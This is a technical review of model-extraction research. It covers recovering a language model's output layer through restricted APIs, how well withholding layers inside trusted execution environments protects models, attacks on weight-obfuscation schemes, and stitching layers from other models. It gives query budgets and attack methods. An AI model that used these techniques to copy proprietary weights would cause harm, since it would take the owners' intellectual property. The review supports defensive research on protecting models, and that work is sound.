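Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed the bias setting and showed only the log-probability of the token the model produced. Their attack can still estimate the model's width from these log-probabilities. It sends strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji and Braille, that make the next token hard to predict, and repeats each prompt until the same large set of tokens has appeared under all of them. This yields a smaller version of Q. Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with billions of parameters, the attack needed more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million. It gives rough estimates of the width and, from response times,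 of the depth and total number of parameters, but it recovers no part of W.

Other recent attacks extract more from a model but need more access through its interface. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) describes how to recover an approximate W from the order of the tokens alone, without probabilities. On Pythia 70M, a very small open model, this took rankings of roughly 16,000 tokens, whereas OpenAI's old interface showed five. In October 2026, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* reported extracting a small model's complete output layer, up to an invertible matrix, using only the tokens the model chose. That attack requires the bias setting. Its rounding trick also recovers the constant that cancels out in the formula above, with at most 52 queries for a pair of logits.

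So a provider with a strict interface can now keep W fairly safe from an attacker who has nothing else.

### When the attacker has all the other layers

An owner who releases everything except W is in a much weaker position, because the attacker can run the exposed layers and compute h exactly for any input, leaving no unknown G. In the toy model, an attacker might know that two inputs have features (3, 1) and (1, 2), and see logits of 5 and 0 for token 4. Solving 3a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 0 then gives (2, −1), the true row of W for that token. In general, d + 1 varied inputs are enough to recover the weights and a constant term.

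Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues carried out this attack on text classifiers in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021). Each classifier consisted of a public encoder, BERT, which turns a text into 768 features, followed by a private linear layer. When the owner had left BERT unchanged, 769 queries produced a replica that agreed with the target on every test input in a film-review task. Full agreement on a harder task, judging how two sentences are logically related, took about twice as many queries. The attacker only has to know the inputs' features, so ordinary sentences will do, and the owner would have trouble telling the attack from normal use.

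The attack worked less well when the owner had fine-tuned BERT along with the last layer and the attacker had only the original BERT. Agreement fell to 83% on the film reviews and 44% on the sentence pairs, where guessing would give about 33%. Most owners would fine-tune, since this raised the target's own accuracy on the sentence pairs from 43% to 83%. However, this result doesn't support withholding only the last layer, because the attacker did worse for lack of the fine-tuned encoder, which is everything before that layer. An owner who releases the fine-tuned encoder and withholds W gives the attacker the part it was missing, which makes the attack easy again.

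Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tried a hybrid attack. They trained a replica from the public encoder in the usual way, then replaced its last layer with one they solved for by least squares. In the best case, with 39,270 queries, this raised agreement on the sentence pairs from 65.4% to 69.4%. For the standard BERT model, agreement fell slightly. Solving for the last layer exactly helps little if the features going into it are only approximate.

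One recent result appears to contradict this, because knowing the true features seems to have made an attacker's replica less accurate. *Gecko* (2026) describes an image classifier with a public encoder, a private one-layer head and 95.48% accuracy. With 6,400 queries, an attacker who could retrain every layer built a replica with 85.71% accuracy. Another attacker, who kept the exact public encoder frozen and trained only the head, reached just 55.81%.

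The method of attack probably explains the low score. Both attackers trained on the target's probabilities for ImageNet pictures, rather than the collection the target was built to classify, and neither solved for the head algebraically. If the head is linear in the encoder's features, least squares should recover it from little more than one query per feature. The low score would then be a result of poor training and would not show how well the head was protected.

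Returning only the chosen token, without probabilities, would slow an attacker down, but fitting a linear layer to known features is still routine.

Withholding some of the last transformer blocks together with W is a better defense. This puts attention and other non-linear steps between the exposed features and the logits, so the algebra no longer works. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending their attack past a single layer. The attacker has to train replacements instead. When Huang and colleagues tested this on withheld blocks, the replicas regained most of the target's performance, even from random weights. Withholding a few non-linear layers at the end of a network therefore prevents exact recovery but not relearning.

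### What a stolen output layer is worth

Withholding the last layer protects little, and stealing it also gains an attacker little. In Llama2-7B, W has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the model. It determines which lists of logits the model can produce, and h determines which of these it produces for a given prompt. Someone who has stolen the toy model's W knows how the score of token 4 relates to the scores of tokens 1 and 2, but not which prompts make any of them high, because only the earlier layers process the prompt. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had stolen.

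Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, argue that recovering a model's output matrix can be the first step towards a full copy. They used fewer than 10,000 queries to recover the matrix of distilGPT-2, an open model with six blocks and about 81 million parameters. They kept this matrix fixed in the replica while training the replica's transformer blocks on the target's outputs for text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They built replicas with four to eight blocks, and reported that the six-block replica's perplexity was 7.3% higher than the target's and that it reproduced 97.6% of the target's "hidden-state geometry".

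The problem is the target's own perplexity, which was 1,826. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's next-token predictions are, and a perplexity of 100 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 100 tokens. GPT-2 Small, from which distilGPT-2 was distilled, scores about 30 on the same collection. Something must have gone wrong in the set-up or the measurement, because a model with a perplexity of 1,826 can't write a sensible sentence. A model that ignored the prompt and predicted tokens only from how common each one is might do about as well. The replica's score of 1,959 is close to the target's, but this shows only that both models predicted the text very badly.

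The other measurements don't rescue the claim:

- The divergence between the target's probabilities and the replicas' ranged from 13.9 to 19.3. A replica that gave all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability could score at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,257. Unless the published figures are sums over several tokens or include some scaling factor, the replicas matched the target worse than a uniform guess would have.
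- The 97.6% is a cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way. Vectors inside GPT-2 models tend to point in similar directions whatever the text, so the number means little without a baseline, such as the similarity between vectors for two unrelated passages.
- Results on a second collection, WikiText-103, were nearly the same, with a perplexity of 1,837 for the target. Gharami and colleagues present this as a test on unseen data, but the two collections share their test articles.

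The attack also assumes an interface that returns more logits than the model has features, which for distilGPT-2 means at least 769 per query.

Models in the GPT-2 family use the same matrix, W, to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to turn vectors into logits at the end. An owner who releases the input embeddings of such a model therefore also releases W, even if they withhold the last layer.

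Even with a healthy target, the experiment couldn't have shown that the stolen layer helped, because Gharami and colleagues report no control. They would have needed to train the same replica on the same outputs, but with a randomly initialized output matrix.

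## The case that no choice of layers protects a finished model

DarkneTZ withholds the last layers of a network and SOLID the first. A third view is that neither choice helps much, because training on private data changes every layer. An attacker who has most of the layers therefore already has most of what the owner wanted to protect. The main evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the same attack against five published ways of dividing a network between a TEE and an ordinary graphics processor. On average, all five left the attacker with a replica almost as good as the target.

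### Five ways to divide a network

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 systems published between 2018 and 2023, set aside five that didn't suit their test, and sorted the other ten into five groups. They tested one system from each group, with the settings its designers recommended:

- DarkneTZ keeps the last layer in the TEE.
- Serdab keeps the first four layers.
- Magnitude keeps the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, along with the ReLU steps.
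- SOTER keeps a random 20% of the layers and multiplies the weights of the others by a constant to disguise them.
- ShadowNet keeps the ReLU steps and scrambles the convolution layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture.

As Li, Zhang and colleagues note in *TEESlice* (2024), an extended version of the same study, Serdab's designers wanted to hide users' pictures from a cloud server. DarkneTZ's designers were mostly worried about membership inference. A poor result against copying therefore doesn't mean that either system fails at its intended purpose. Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet, however, were designed to protect the model.

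The 12 target models came from public versions of three image networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each one separately on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 (photographs in ten classes) and UTKFace (faces labelled with one of four races).

The attacker fills in the protected layers from the public base model and can ask the target only for labels, using less than 1% of the training data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training pictures, so the attacker gets fewer than 500 answers, which for CIFAR-100 means fewer than five per class on average. Label-only answers seem realistic for phones, since all 24 Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked gave users only a label.

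The designers of DarkneTZ and Magnitude had reported good protection, but their attackers had no public model or public data to start from.

### What the attacker got

The table shows the replica's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a replica built with the whole network withheld. The 20-case column also includes results from two deeper networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, which Li and colleagues pooled with the first 12 cases.

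| Withheld part | Average over 12 cases | Average over 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28 | 4.57 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 3.92 | 4.27 |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 4.03 | 4.10 |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 3.76 | 4.20 |
| ReLU steps, with convolutions scrambled (ShadowNet) | 4.28 | 4.56 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both of ShadowNet's figures look slightly too high, because the accuracies they are based on give averages of 3.98 over 12 cases and 4.39 over 20. The other figures match the published accuracies.

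In plain percentages, the attacker's accuracy over the 12 cases averaged 84.2% with nothing withheld and 24.3% with everything withheld. Under the five schemes, it averaged between 73.1% and 78.9%. Full protection therefore lowered the attacker's accuracy by about 60 percentage points, while the schemes lowered it by between 5 and 11.

The replicas built with everything withheld were surprisingly bad. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 14.6% and 24.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. Jagielski and colleagues reached 53.35% on the same dataset with only 250 queries and ordinary training. A better attack on the fully withheld model would shrink all the ratios in the table. That wouldn't make the five schemes safer, since a replica with 75% accuracy is useful whatever the ratio. But "as safe as withholding everything" is a weaker guarantee than these numbers suggest.

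The replicas were also good enough for a second kind of attack. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier misread it, and changes that fool a replica often fool the target as well. With only the last layer withheld, changes designed on the replica fooled the target at least 95% of the time in all 20 cases. With everything withheld, the highest rate was 27.5%. (The published rates for the first four layers are identical to the fidelity figures, apparently by mistake.)

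### First layers or last layers?

On average, the replica does about as well with the last layer withheld as with the first four withheld, but which choice protects the model better varies from case to case. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the replica reached 77.15% with the last layer withheld and 63.58% with the first four withheld, so withholding the early layers gave better protection. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the figures were 70.11% and 78.01%, so withholding the last layer was better.

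Even the order of the averages depends on a single case. Withholding the last layer gave slightly better protection over 12 cases and slightly worse protection over 20. The order reversed because of ResNet34 with CIFAR-10, where the replica missing the first four layers scored only 30.88%, while the one missing the last layer scored 86.28%. Without that case, the last layer would still be the better one to withhold, by 4.12 to 4.18. On the same pictures, the replica of the smaller ResNet18 still scored 93.94% without the first four layers, against 95.91% with nothing withheld. The failure on ResNet34 could be a real property of that network or the result of one bad training run. The published table can't settle which, because it doesn't give the spread across repeated runs.

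Zhang and colleagues treat the variation between cases as irregular, but their results show one pattern. On CIFAR-100, withholding the last layer protected all five networks better than withholding the first four layers. On the other three datasets, which have ten classes or fewer, withholding the first four layers was better in 11 of 15 cases, often by a point or two. This is probably because a public model trained on other classes doesn't include a last layer that fits the new ones, so the attacker has to learn it almost from scratch. That is much harder with 100 classes and fewer than five examples of each. The number of classes may therefore matter as much as the position of the layer.

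The comparison is also uneven because it tests one late layer against four early ones. The early layers' narrow advantage in most of the small-class cases is therefore weak evidence about which single layer is harder to replace.

Huang and colleagues found a much larger difference between early and late layers, but their attackers filled the gap with random weights.

### How much an owner has to withhold

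If a few layers aren't enough, the obvious remedy is to withhold more. Zhang and colleagues looked for the cheapest split that would protect a model as well as withholding all of it. They wrote this as

C* = arg min U(C), subject to |S(C) − S_all| < Δ.

Here C is a way of splitting the network, U(C) is the share of the network's computation that runs in the TEE, S(C) is the replica's accuracy, S_all is its accuracy with everything withheld, and Δ is the largest difference between the two accuracies that the owner will tolerate. They used the share of computation to measure how much a split slows the network, because a TEE runs about 30 times slower than a graphics processor. Tests on a real TEE confirmed that running time rises with this share.

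They then extended the withheld part step by step, from the end of the network or from the beginning, and also tried growing shares of the largest weights and of randomly chosen layers. The averages over the 12 cases were:

| Where the withheld part grows | Share of computation needed |
|---|---|
| From the end | 82.1% |
| From the beginning | 94.9% |
| Largest weights first | 90.6% |
| Random layers | 95.4% |

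Starting from the end required a little less on average, but the amount varied widely between models and datasets. AlexNet needed 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 39.44% on STL10 and UTKFace. ResNet18 needed 37.46% on UTKFace and 100% on the other datasets. An owner couldn't have predicted these percentages from the architecture and would have to run the attack on each new model to find them.

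This criterion is strict because the replica must be about as bad as one built from the public model and a few hundred labels, which on CIFAR-10 means close to guessing. An owner who only wanted to keep the replica below 50% accuracy could withhold less. The results also don't quite show that no choice of layers works, since withholding the last layers, with a bit under 40% of the computation, was enough in three of the 12 cases. Zhang and colleagues did show that no rule for withholding a small share of the computation works across networks and tasks.

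The results for membership inference were clearer. To reduce that attack to its level under full protection, the withheld part had to contain 16.5% of the model's computation on average when it grew from the end, and 68.5% when it grew from the beginning. This supports the argument behind DarkneTZ for membership inference, the threat it was meant to stop.

### Dividing the network before training it

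Zhang and colleagues say the problem is that owners train the whole network on private data before deciding which part to protect. By then, training has adjusted every weight, including those the owners will expose.

The results fit this explanation. An attacker with only the public model and a few hundred labels made almost no progress toward the target, whereas one who also had the exposed layers got most of the way there. The exposed layers must have made the difference. If so, an owner should be able to expose layers safely as long as they were never trained on private data.

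TEESlice, the system they propose, works this way:

1. Take a public model as the backbone and leave its weights unchanged. The image experiments used ResNet18.
2. Add small private layers, called slices, that connect nearby layers of the backbone. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds into.
3. Train the slices on the private data. Alongside each slice, train a number α that sets how strongly the slice affects the result, and penalise the network for using many slices.
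4. Remove every slice whose α is below 0.05. Then keep removing the slices with the smallest α and retraining, but only while accuracy stays above 99% of what an ordinary fine-tuned model achieves.
5. Run the remaining slices and the ReLU steps in the TEE, and the rest of the backbone on the graphics processor.

The slices have to be spread through the network. An earlier system, eNNclave, also used an unchanged public backbone but put everything private into the last layer. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on their own cases, accuracy fell by 34% on average.

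The features that constantly pass between the TEE and the graphics processor create another leak. An attacker who can see a slice's inputs and outputs can fit a copy of it, just as an attacker can solve for a missing last layer. TEESlice prevents this by adding a random mask to the features before they leave the TEE.

Suppose a backbone layer multiplies its input by 3 and the feature is 5. The TEE picks a random mask, say 40, adds it to the feature, and sends 45 to the graphics processor, which returns 135. The TEE has already computed that the mask alone would give 120, so it subtracts 120 and gets 15, the correct answer. The real system does the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so the masked value reveals nothing about the feature. The ReLU steps stay in the TEE because this method works only for linear layers, where the effect of the mask is separate from the effect of the feature.

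The device's owner could also tamper with the graphics processor's results and watch how the TEE reacts. To catch this, the TEE uses Freivalds' algorithm, a randomized check on matrix multiplication. If the layer's weight matrix is W, the TEE picks a random vector s and computes Ws in advance. When the graphics processor returns the product of a feature vector h and W, the TEE checks that this result multiplied by s equals h multiplied by Ws. This takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

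### What TEESlice achieves and what it costs

Replicas built against TEESlice were 1.23 times as accurate as those built with everything withheld, compared with 3.76 times for the best of the five older schemes. Accuracy averaged 29.1% against TEESlice and 24.3% with everything withheld. The gap was wider for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where the replica scored 30.87% against TEESlice and 14.62% with everything withheld, though neither replica would be of much use.

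Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker up to 30,000 labelled answers and found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full protection (p = 0.81). An attacker with that many answers can learn a lot from queries alone, which TEESlice isn't designed to prevent.

This protection needed 4.95% of the network's computation inside the TEE on average, and between 0.34% and 12.48% in individual cases. On a desktop computer, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 pictures per second, and 30 is enough for real-time use. With the whole network in the TEE, the rate was below eight. TEESlice was still slower than running without protection, as unprotected AlexNet processed 495 pictures per second on the same machine.

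Excluding AlexNet, accuracy fell on average by only 0.34% of its original value. AlexNet's accuracy improved, because ResNet18 is a better backbone. The losses were larger on CIFAR-100, the hardest task, where ResNet18 fell from 79.94% to 76.79% and ResNet34 from 81.00% to 76.53%. Both drops exceed the 1% that the pruning procedure is supposed to allow.

The speed tests leave out the computation needed to prepare the masks. The TEE must never use a mask twice, and working out a mask's effect on a layer takes as much computation as running the layer. Either the TEE does this work in advance or the vendor does it and sends the results to the device, so a device in constant use could run out of masks. Several reviewers of the 2023 paper raised this problem. Zhang and colleagues answered that the device could request a new batch whenever its supply ran low, which works only if it has a connection.

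TEESlice's biggest restriction is that it can't protect a model that already exists. The owner has to start again from a public backbone and train the slices, although the total training time is about the same as for ordinary fine-tuning. The method also assumes that a suitable public backbone exists. A company that trained its model from scratch has no public part to expose, because all of the weights came from private training.

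### Extending TEESlice to larger models

The 2023 study included one language test, on BART, a small language model by current standards, fine-tuned for three text classification tasks. Replicas averaged 55.49% against TEESlice, compared with 56.05% when everything was withheld and 81.46% when nothing was.

Li and colleagues adapted the design to larger transformers with LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to the original. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns and an inner dimension of 4, the thin pair has 6,144 weights and the original has 589,824. These pairs become the private slices. Because the α values are hard to train in a large model, the pruning step removes the pairs whose weights have the smallest total magnitude.

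Attention causes trouble for the masks. An ordinary layer multiplies features by fixed weights, but attention multiplies features by other features. If q and k are two features and r and s are their masks, the graphics processor computes

(q + r)(k + s) = qk + qs + rk + rs.

The TEE needs qk. It can compute rs in advance, but qs and rk depend on the input, and each takes as much work to compute as qk itself, so using the graphics processor saves nothing. Li and colleagues suggest replacing some attention steps with a simpler version that only multiplies features by fixed weights. During training, a number for each layer would show where the network can tolerate the change. They report no results for this idea.

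The experiments on "large language models" actually used vision transformers, which classify pictures. The slices took between 0.07% and 0.11% of the computation, but this leaves out the attention steps, which would also have to stay in the TEE. Accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of the original model. Li and colleagues didn't run a stealing attack on these models, though the argument that the exposed part contains nothing private still applies to them. It is not yet known whether the system would run fast enough on a large language model.

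### Hiding part of every layer

Another response is to keep the finished model and protect part of each layer. Magnitude protects the largest weights. It relies on the fact that adding noise to a few of these weights makes a network work very badly. But an attacker with a public model can replace the protected weights with that model's values instead of noise, and fine-tuning may not have changed those values much.

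This probably explains why withholding the largest 1% of weights usually achieved so little. In two exceptions, both on ResNet34, it left the replica scoring about as well as one built with none of the weights. The replica scored 14.31% on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.07% with none of the weights, and 45.87% on UTKFace, compared with 46.16%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why these two cases differed.

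Withholding the non-linear steps removes even less, because a ReLU has no weights and the attacker knows what it does. ShadowNet's protection therefore has to come from scrambling the convolution layers, which it does by adding random masks to the filters and shuffling their order. However, it has only about one mask for every five filters, and this reuse let Zhang and colleagues remove the masks. They then recovered the original positions of more than 95% of the filters by comparing them with the public model.

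Later schemes scramble the matrices of language models in similar ways. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights so that each layer outputs features in the wrong order for the next layer's weights, and the TEE rearranges them in between. Without the TEE, the model produces nonsense.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, looked for a weakness that such schemes share. They found that the weight transformations in seven published systems, including Magnitude, SOTER and TransLinkGuard, are all special cases of one formula:

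W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ.

W is the private weight matrix and W′ is the version the attacker sees. S changes a small number of entries. L is a low-rank matrix, so its columns all lie in a space with only a few dimensions. D scales each column, and Π reorders the columns. Most of the systems use only one of these four operations.

The formula is so restricted because the TEE has to undo the scrambling with little computation. Adding a completely random matrix to W would hide it well, but removing the matrix's effect would take as much computation as running the layer in the TEE.

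The operations that take little compute leave the direction of each column largely recoverable. Suppose a column of W is (3, 4), and the scheme doubles it and moves it somewhere else in the matrix. The attacker sees (6, 8), which points the same way. If the matching column in the public model is (3.1, 3.9), it points in nearly the same direction, while an unrelated column such as (−4, 3) is at right angles to (6, 8). The attacker can therefore use the public model to help put the columns back in order. The other two operations don't prevent this, because S leaves most entries alone and L affects only a few dimensions out of hundreds.

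Zhou and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness and tried it on the weight transformations of five systems: NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak. The targets were four models they had fine-tuned for classification: BERT-Base, a vision transformer and two Qwen2.5 language models, the larger with 1.5 billion parameters. As in the 2023 study, the attacker knew the public base model and had at most 1% of the task data.

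| What the attacker uses | Average accuracy of the replica |
|---|---|
| The public model only | 62.5% |
| The scrambled weights as they are | 40% to 41% |
| The scrambled weights after the attack | 90.3% to 90.6% |
| The unprotected weights | 91.1% |

In the second row, an attacker who simply starts training from the scrambled weights does worse than one who ignores them, so designers might have thought these schemes were safe. But against each of the five schemes, the attack recovered at least about 97% of the advantage an attacker would get from unprotected weights. ArrowCloak, which combines three of the four operations, did no better than the schemes that use only one.

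Each of these results comes from a single run, and the largest model is small by current standards. The tests also left out ShadowNet and CoreGuard, another scheme that shuffles weights. Still, the results for the five schemes are very consistent across tasks, and a check on BERT-Base showed that the attack worked out almost all of the scrambling correctly instead of relying on the final training. The attack needs a public base model to compare the columns with. TEESlice avoids the attack because the weights it exposes are already public.

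Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger scheme that mixes several columns together, and several rows, so that no single column keeps its direction. Their attack on this scheme did no better on average than the public model alone. This average includes cases where the attack made the replica worse. An attacker who could pick the better of the two replicas each time would average about 1.06 times the public-model result. Most of that excess may not mean much, because it comes from one task where the public-model replica scored 51.17%, barely above chance.

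The new scheme's designers tested it only against the attack they had built for the old ones, and they explicitly don't claim it is secure in general. ArrowCloak's history is a reason for caution. Its designers introduced it in the same paper as an attack that broke earlier shuffling and scaling schemes, and the next attack broke it. The new scheme is also no faster than the ones it would replace. In the prototype, one protected block of BERT-Base took about 0.9 seconds to process 768 tokens, and the model has 12 blocks.

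## Whether layers from another model can fill the gap

Huang and colleagues found that an attacker missing one or two early layers of a language model can't copy any of its function, while Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker missing the first four layers of an image classifier can still copy most of the classifier's function. The attackers filled the gap differently, but the studies also differ in other ways.

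| | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What fills the gap | Random weights | The matching layers of a public base model |
| Target models | Language models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters | Image classifiers |
| How the owner made the target | Pre-training from scratch, plus chat training for the two Llama models | Fine-tuning a public model |
| Attacker's data | 51,000 to 500,000 examples, with full outputs | Labels only, for less than 1% of the size of the training set |
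| Early layers withheld | One or two (2.5% to 6.25% of the weights) | Four |
| Late layers withheld | Usually one | One |

Both results can be true because the studies tested different attackers. One attacker had no public model related to the target, while the other could download the model the target was trained from. The studies differ in so many ways that we can't be sure filling the gap with that model's layers explains the whole disagreement. The amount of data can't explain it, though, because the attacker with less data and less informative answers did better.

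Two of the language models, Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-70B-chat, are fine-tuned versions of base models that Meta also released, so a real thief could have downloaded layers similar to the missing ones. Huang and colleagues used these models to stand in for secret ones, so it was reasonable to ignore the public base models. But their results then apply only to secret models with no public base.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, ran a comparison that falls between the two. They fine-tuned five language models, including LLaMA2-7B, and withheld either the first transformer layer, or the last transformer layer and everything after it. The attacker had less than 1% of the training data. Withholding the first layer gave better protection in ten of the 20 combinations of model and task, and withholding the last did in the other ten. On SQuAD, a reading test, the target LLaMA2-7B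 scored 68.34%, while the replica scored 45.01% when the first layer was withheld and 26.34% when the last was. The large advantage of withholding early layers did not appear here, although Huang and colleagues tested the same architecture.

The paper doesn't state what filled the gap, and its scores give conflicting evidence. With the first layer withheld, the replica of LLaMA2-7B solved 15.92% of the GSM8K maths problems. One per cent of GSM8K's training set is about 75 problems, which seems far too few to repair a random layer, so this score suggests that the attacker used public weights. But with everything withheld, the replica solved only 1.04%, whereas the public Llama 2 model solves roughly 15% without any stealing, which suggests random weights. Perhaps the attacker used public weights in the first case and random weights in the second.

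*Taylor Unswift* (2024) describes a scheme that hides some feed-forward weights behind a mathematical approximation. An attacker who replaced the hidden weights in Llama-3-8B with random ones and trained on the original's outputs also got a poor replica, with a perplexity of 256.62, compared with 12.72 for the original.

### Joining two networks

If the target has no public base, an attacker might still use layers from an unrelated model. Research on model stitching tests whether this works by joining the front of one trained network to the back of another with a small trainable connector, without changing either network's weights.

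The connector deals with the problem in the two-layer example from the start, where features in the wrong order or scale ruined the result. Suppose the exposed second layer expects the features 5 and 2, which it subtracts to get a score of 3. A borrowed first layer finds the same features but puts them in the opposite order and makes one of them twice as large, so it outputs 4 and 5. The connector

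M = [0 1; ½ 0]

has two rows, and multiplying it by (4, 5) gives (5, 2), which restores the score. An attacker who sees both models' features for two sufficiently different inputs can solve for M.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measurement. Let r be the borrowed front, A the network that supplies the back, A₍>ℓ₎ its layers after layer ℓ, and S a set of simple connectors, such as linear maps. If 𝓛 is the error on a task, the stitching penalty is

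min over s in S of 𝓛(A₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ r) − 𝓛(A).

The penalty for joining the front of one network to the back of another is the extra error that remains after fitting the best connector between them. For pairs of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, the penalty was close to zero at every depth, at most about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, it stayed within 5 points when one network had learned most of its features without labels. In a control with an untrained random network as the front, the penalty was high, especially when the join came late, so the connector wasn't simply learning the task by itself.

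Bansal and colleagues also found that some borrowed layers are better than the originals. Early layers trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000 when they replaced its own. The first half of a network that had only learned to tell animals from objects also worked about as well as the first half of one trained on all ten classes. Both results help an attacker who needs early layers, since the borrowed ones can come from a different task. However, the researchers fitted their connectors on the task's full training set, and most of their pairs of networks shared an architecture.

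### Stitching language models

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, joined two language models with different architectures: a version of Pythia, which is a transformer, and a version of RWKV, a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of using ordinary attention. Each model has about seven billion parameters and 32 layers, and passes vectors of 4,096 numbers between layers. A connector converts each model's vectors into a shared space and then into the other model's format. It has 268.5 million weights, 1.9% of the two models' combined total, and was trained on only about 232,000 tokens of text from Alpaca.

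In the table, each model is the target in turn, and the other supplies the missing layers. The scores are percentages on ARC-Easy and SciQ, two sets of science questions where guessing scores about 25%.

| Layers taken from the other model | Pythia as target | RWKV as target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 / 81.0 | 61.8 / 67.0 |
| First 5 | 59.6 / 70.9 | 62.2 / 69.2 |
| First 9 | 59.0 / 67.7 | 57.3 / 64.6 |
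| First 17 | 48.6 / 54.5 | 57.5 / 68.0 |
| Last 15 | 57.5 / 68.0 | 48.6 / 54.5 |
| Last 7 | 59.6 / 69.9 | 47.0 / 51.1 |

The early layers were by far the hardest to replace when random weights filled the gap, but not when another model's layers did. Replacing RWKV's first five layers did not measurably lower its score on these tests, while replacing its last seven lowered it by about 15 points. For Pythia, the two replacements lowered the score by about the same amount. The comparison is a bit uneven (five layers against seven, and Pythia is the stronger model), but it gives no sign that early layers are especially hard to replace with another model's.

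The exposed layers also contributed to the combined model's performance. When Kotama and colleagues ran only the first five layers of Pythia and sent the result straight to its output layer, the model scored 26.8% on ARC-Easy, close to guessing. Adding RWKV's last 27 layers raised the score to 62.2%.

These joined models predict text less well than their multiple-choice scores suggest. On WikiText, replacing the front of RWKV with five layers from another model raised its perplexity from 11.3 to 45.0. Replacing the front of Pythia raised its perplexity from 16.2 to 93.9. This was partly because the connector had been trained only on Alpaca. A linear map fitted to about 40,000 tokens of WikiText lowered the joined RWKV model's perplexity to 21.7, but a similar map didn't help the joined Pythia model.

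With that linear map and borrowed layers, 40,000 pairs of vectors were enough to produce a language model that was clearly damaged but still worked. SEM trained a random layer on up to 26 million pairs, and its replica still did no better than guessing. The models and tests were different, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that starting from trained layers matters more than having a lot of data.

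Models of different sizes can be joined too. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. They joined the models about halfway through in the two smaller pairs and about three-quarters of the way through in the Gemma pair. These are the losses on web text, where lower is better.

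| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small front, large back | Large front, small back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six models that joined the small model to half of the large one did worse than the small model alone. Any stitching attack ought to beat the public model, because a thief can always use that model as it is. *NinaXander* barely passes this test. Pythia with RWKV's first five layers beat RWKV alone by 3.9 points on SciQ but was 2.2 points worse on ARC-Easy.

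However, none of these researchers was trying to steal a model. Chen and colleagues replaced at least half of a model, while an owner might withhold only two layers. Both teams also stopped after fitting the connector. An attacker would go on to train the whole replica on the target's outputs, so these scores are closer to a starting point than to the best an attacker could do.

The connector and the place where the models are joined both affect the result somewhat. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that a small non-linear connector generally worked better than a linear one between large vision models. *KLAS* (2026) chooses where to join models by comparing each layer's next-token predictions. When the front of Llama 3.2 1B was joined to the back of the 3B model, this method improved a measure of overlap with reference answers by at most 0.017 over choosing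 the join by layer count.

Each language model in these experiments used the same tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, as its partner. If the tokenisers differ, it isn't clear how to pair the vectors. For example, if one model reads "unhappy" as a single token and the other reads "un" and "happy", the first produces one vector where the second needs two. An attacker would have to find a rule for matching them, and how much damage this would do is unknown.

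A successful stitch doesn't prove that two networks represent the same information. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that stitches between small image networks could reach high accuracy even when they joined a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of the other. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) even stitched clustered random noise into trained image classifiers.

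An attacker doesn't need them to, as long as the replica gives the right outputs. But these results are a good reason to distrust high accuracy on a single classification task. The connector may pass on only the information that separates the classes in that task, so a stolen language model needs testing on text very different from the connector's training data.

### How far fine-tuning moves a layer

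When the target does have a public base, the attacker can put the base's layers in the gap without any connector. Write a withheld weight matrix as

W = W₀ + Δ,

where W₀ is the public matrix and Δ is the change made by fine-tuning. If the attacker uses W₀ and the incoming features h are correct, the error in the layer's output is Δh. A layer with Δ = 0 has no protection at all, since the owner is withholding something anyone can download. This can easily happen. Some owners freeze the early layers during fine-tuning, and many who use LoRA train corrections for only some of the matrices.

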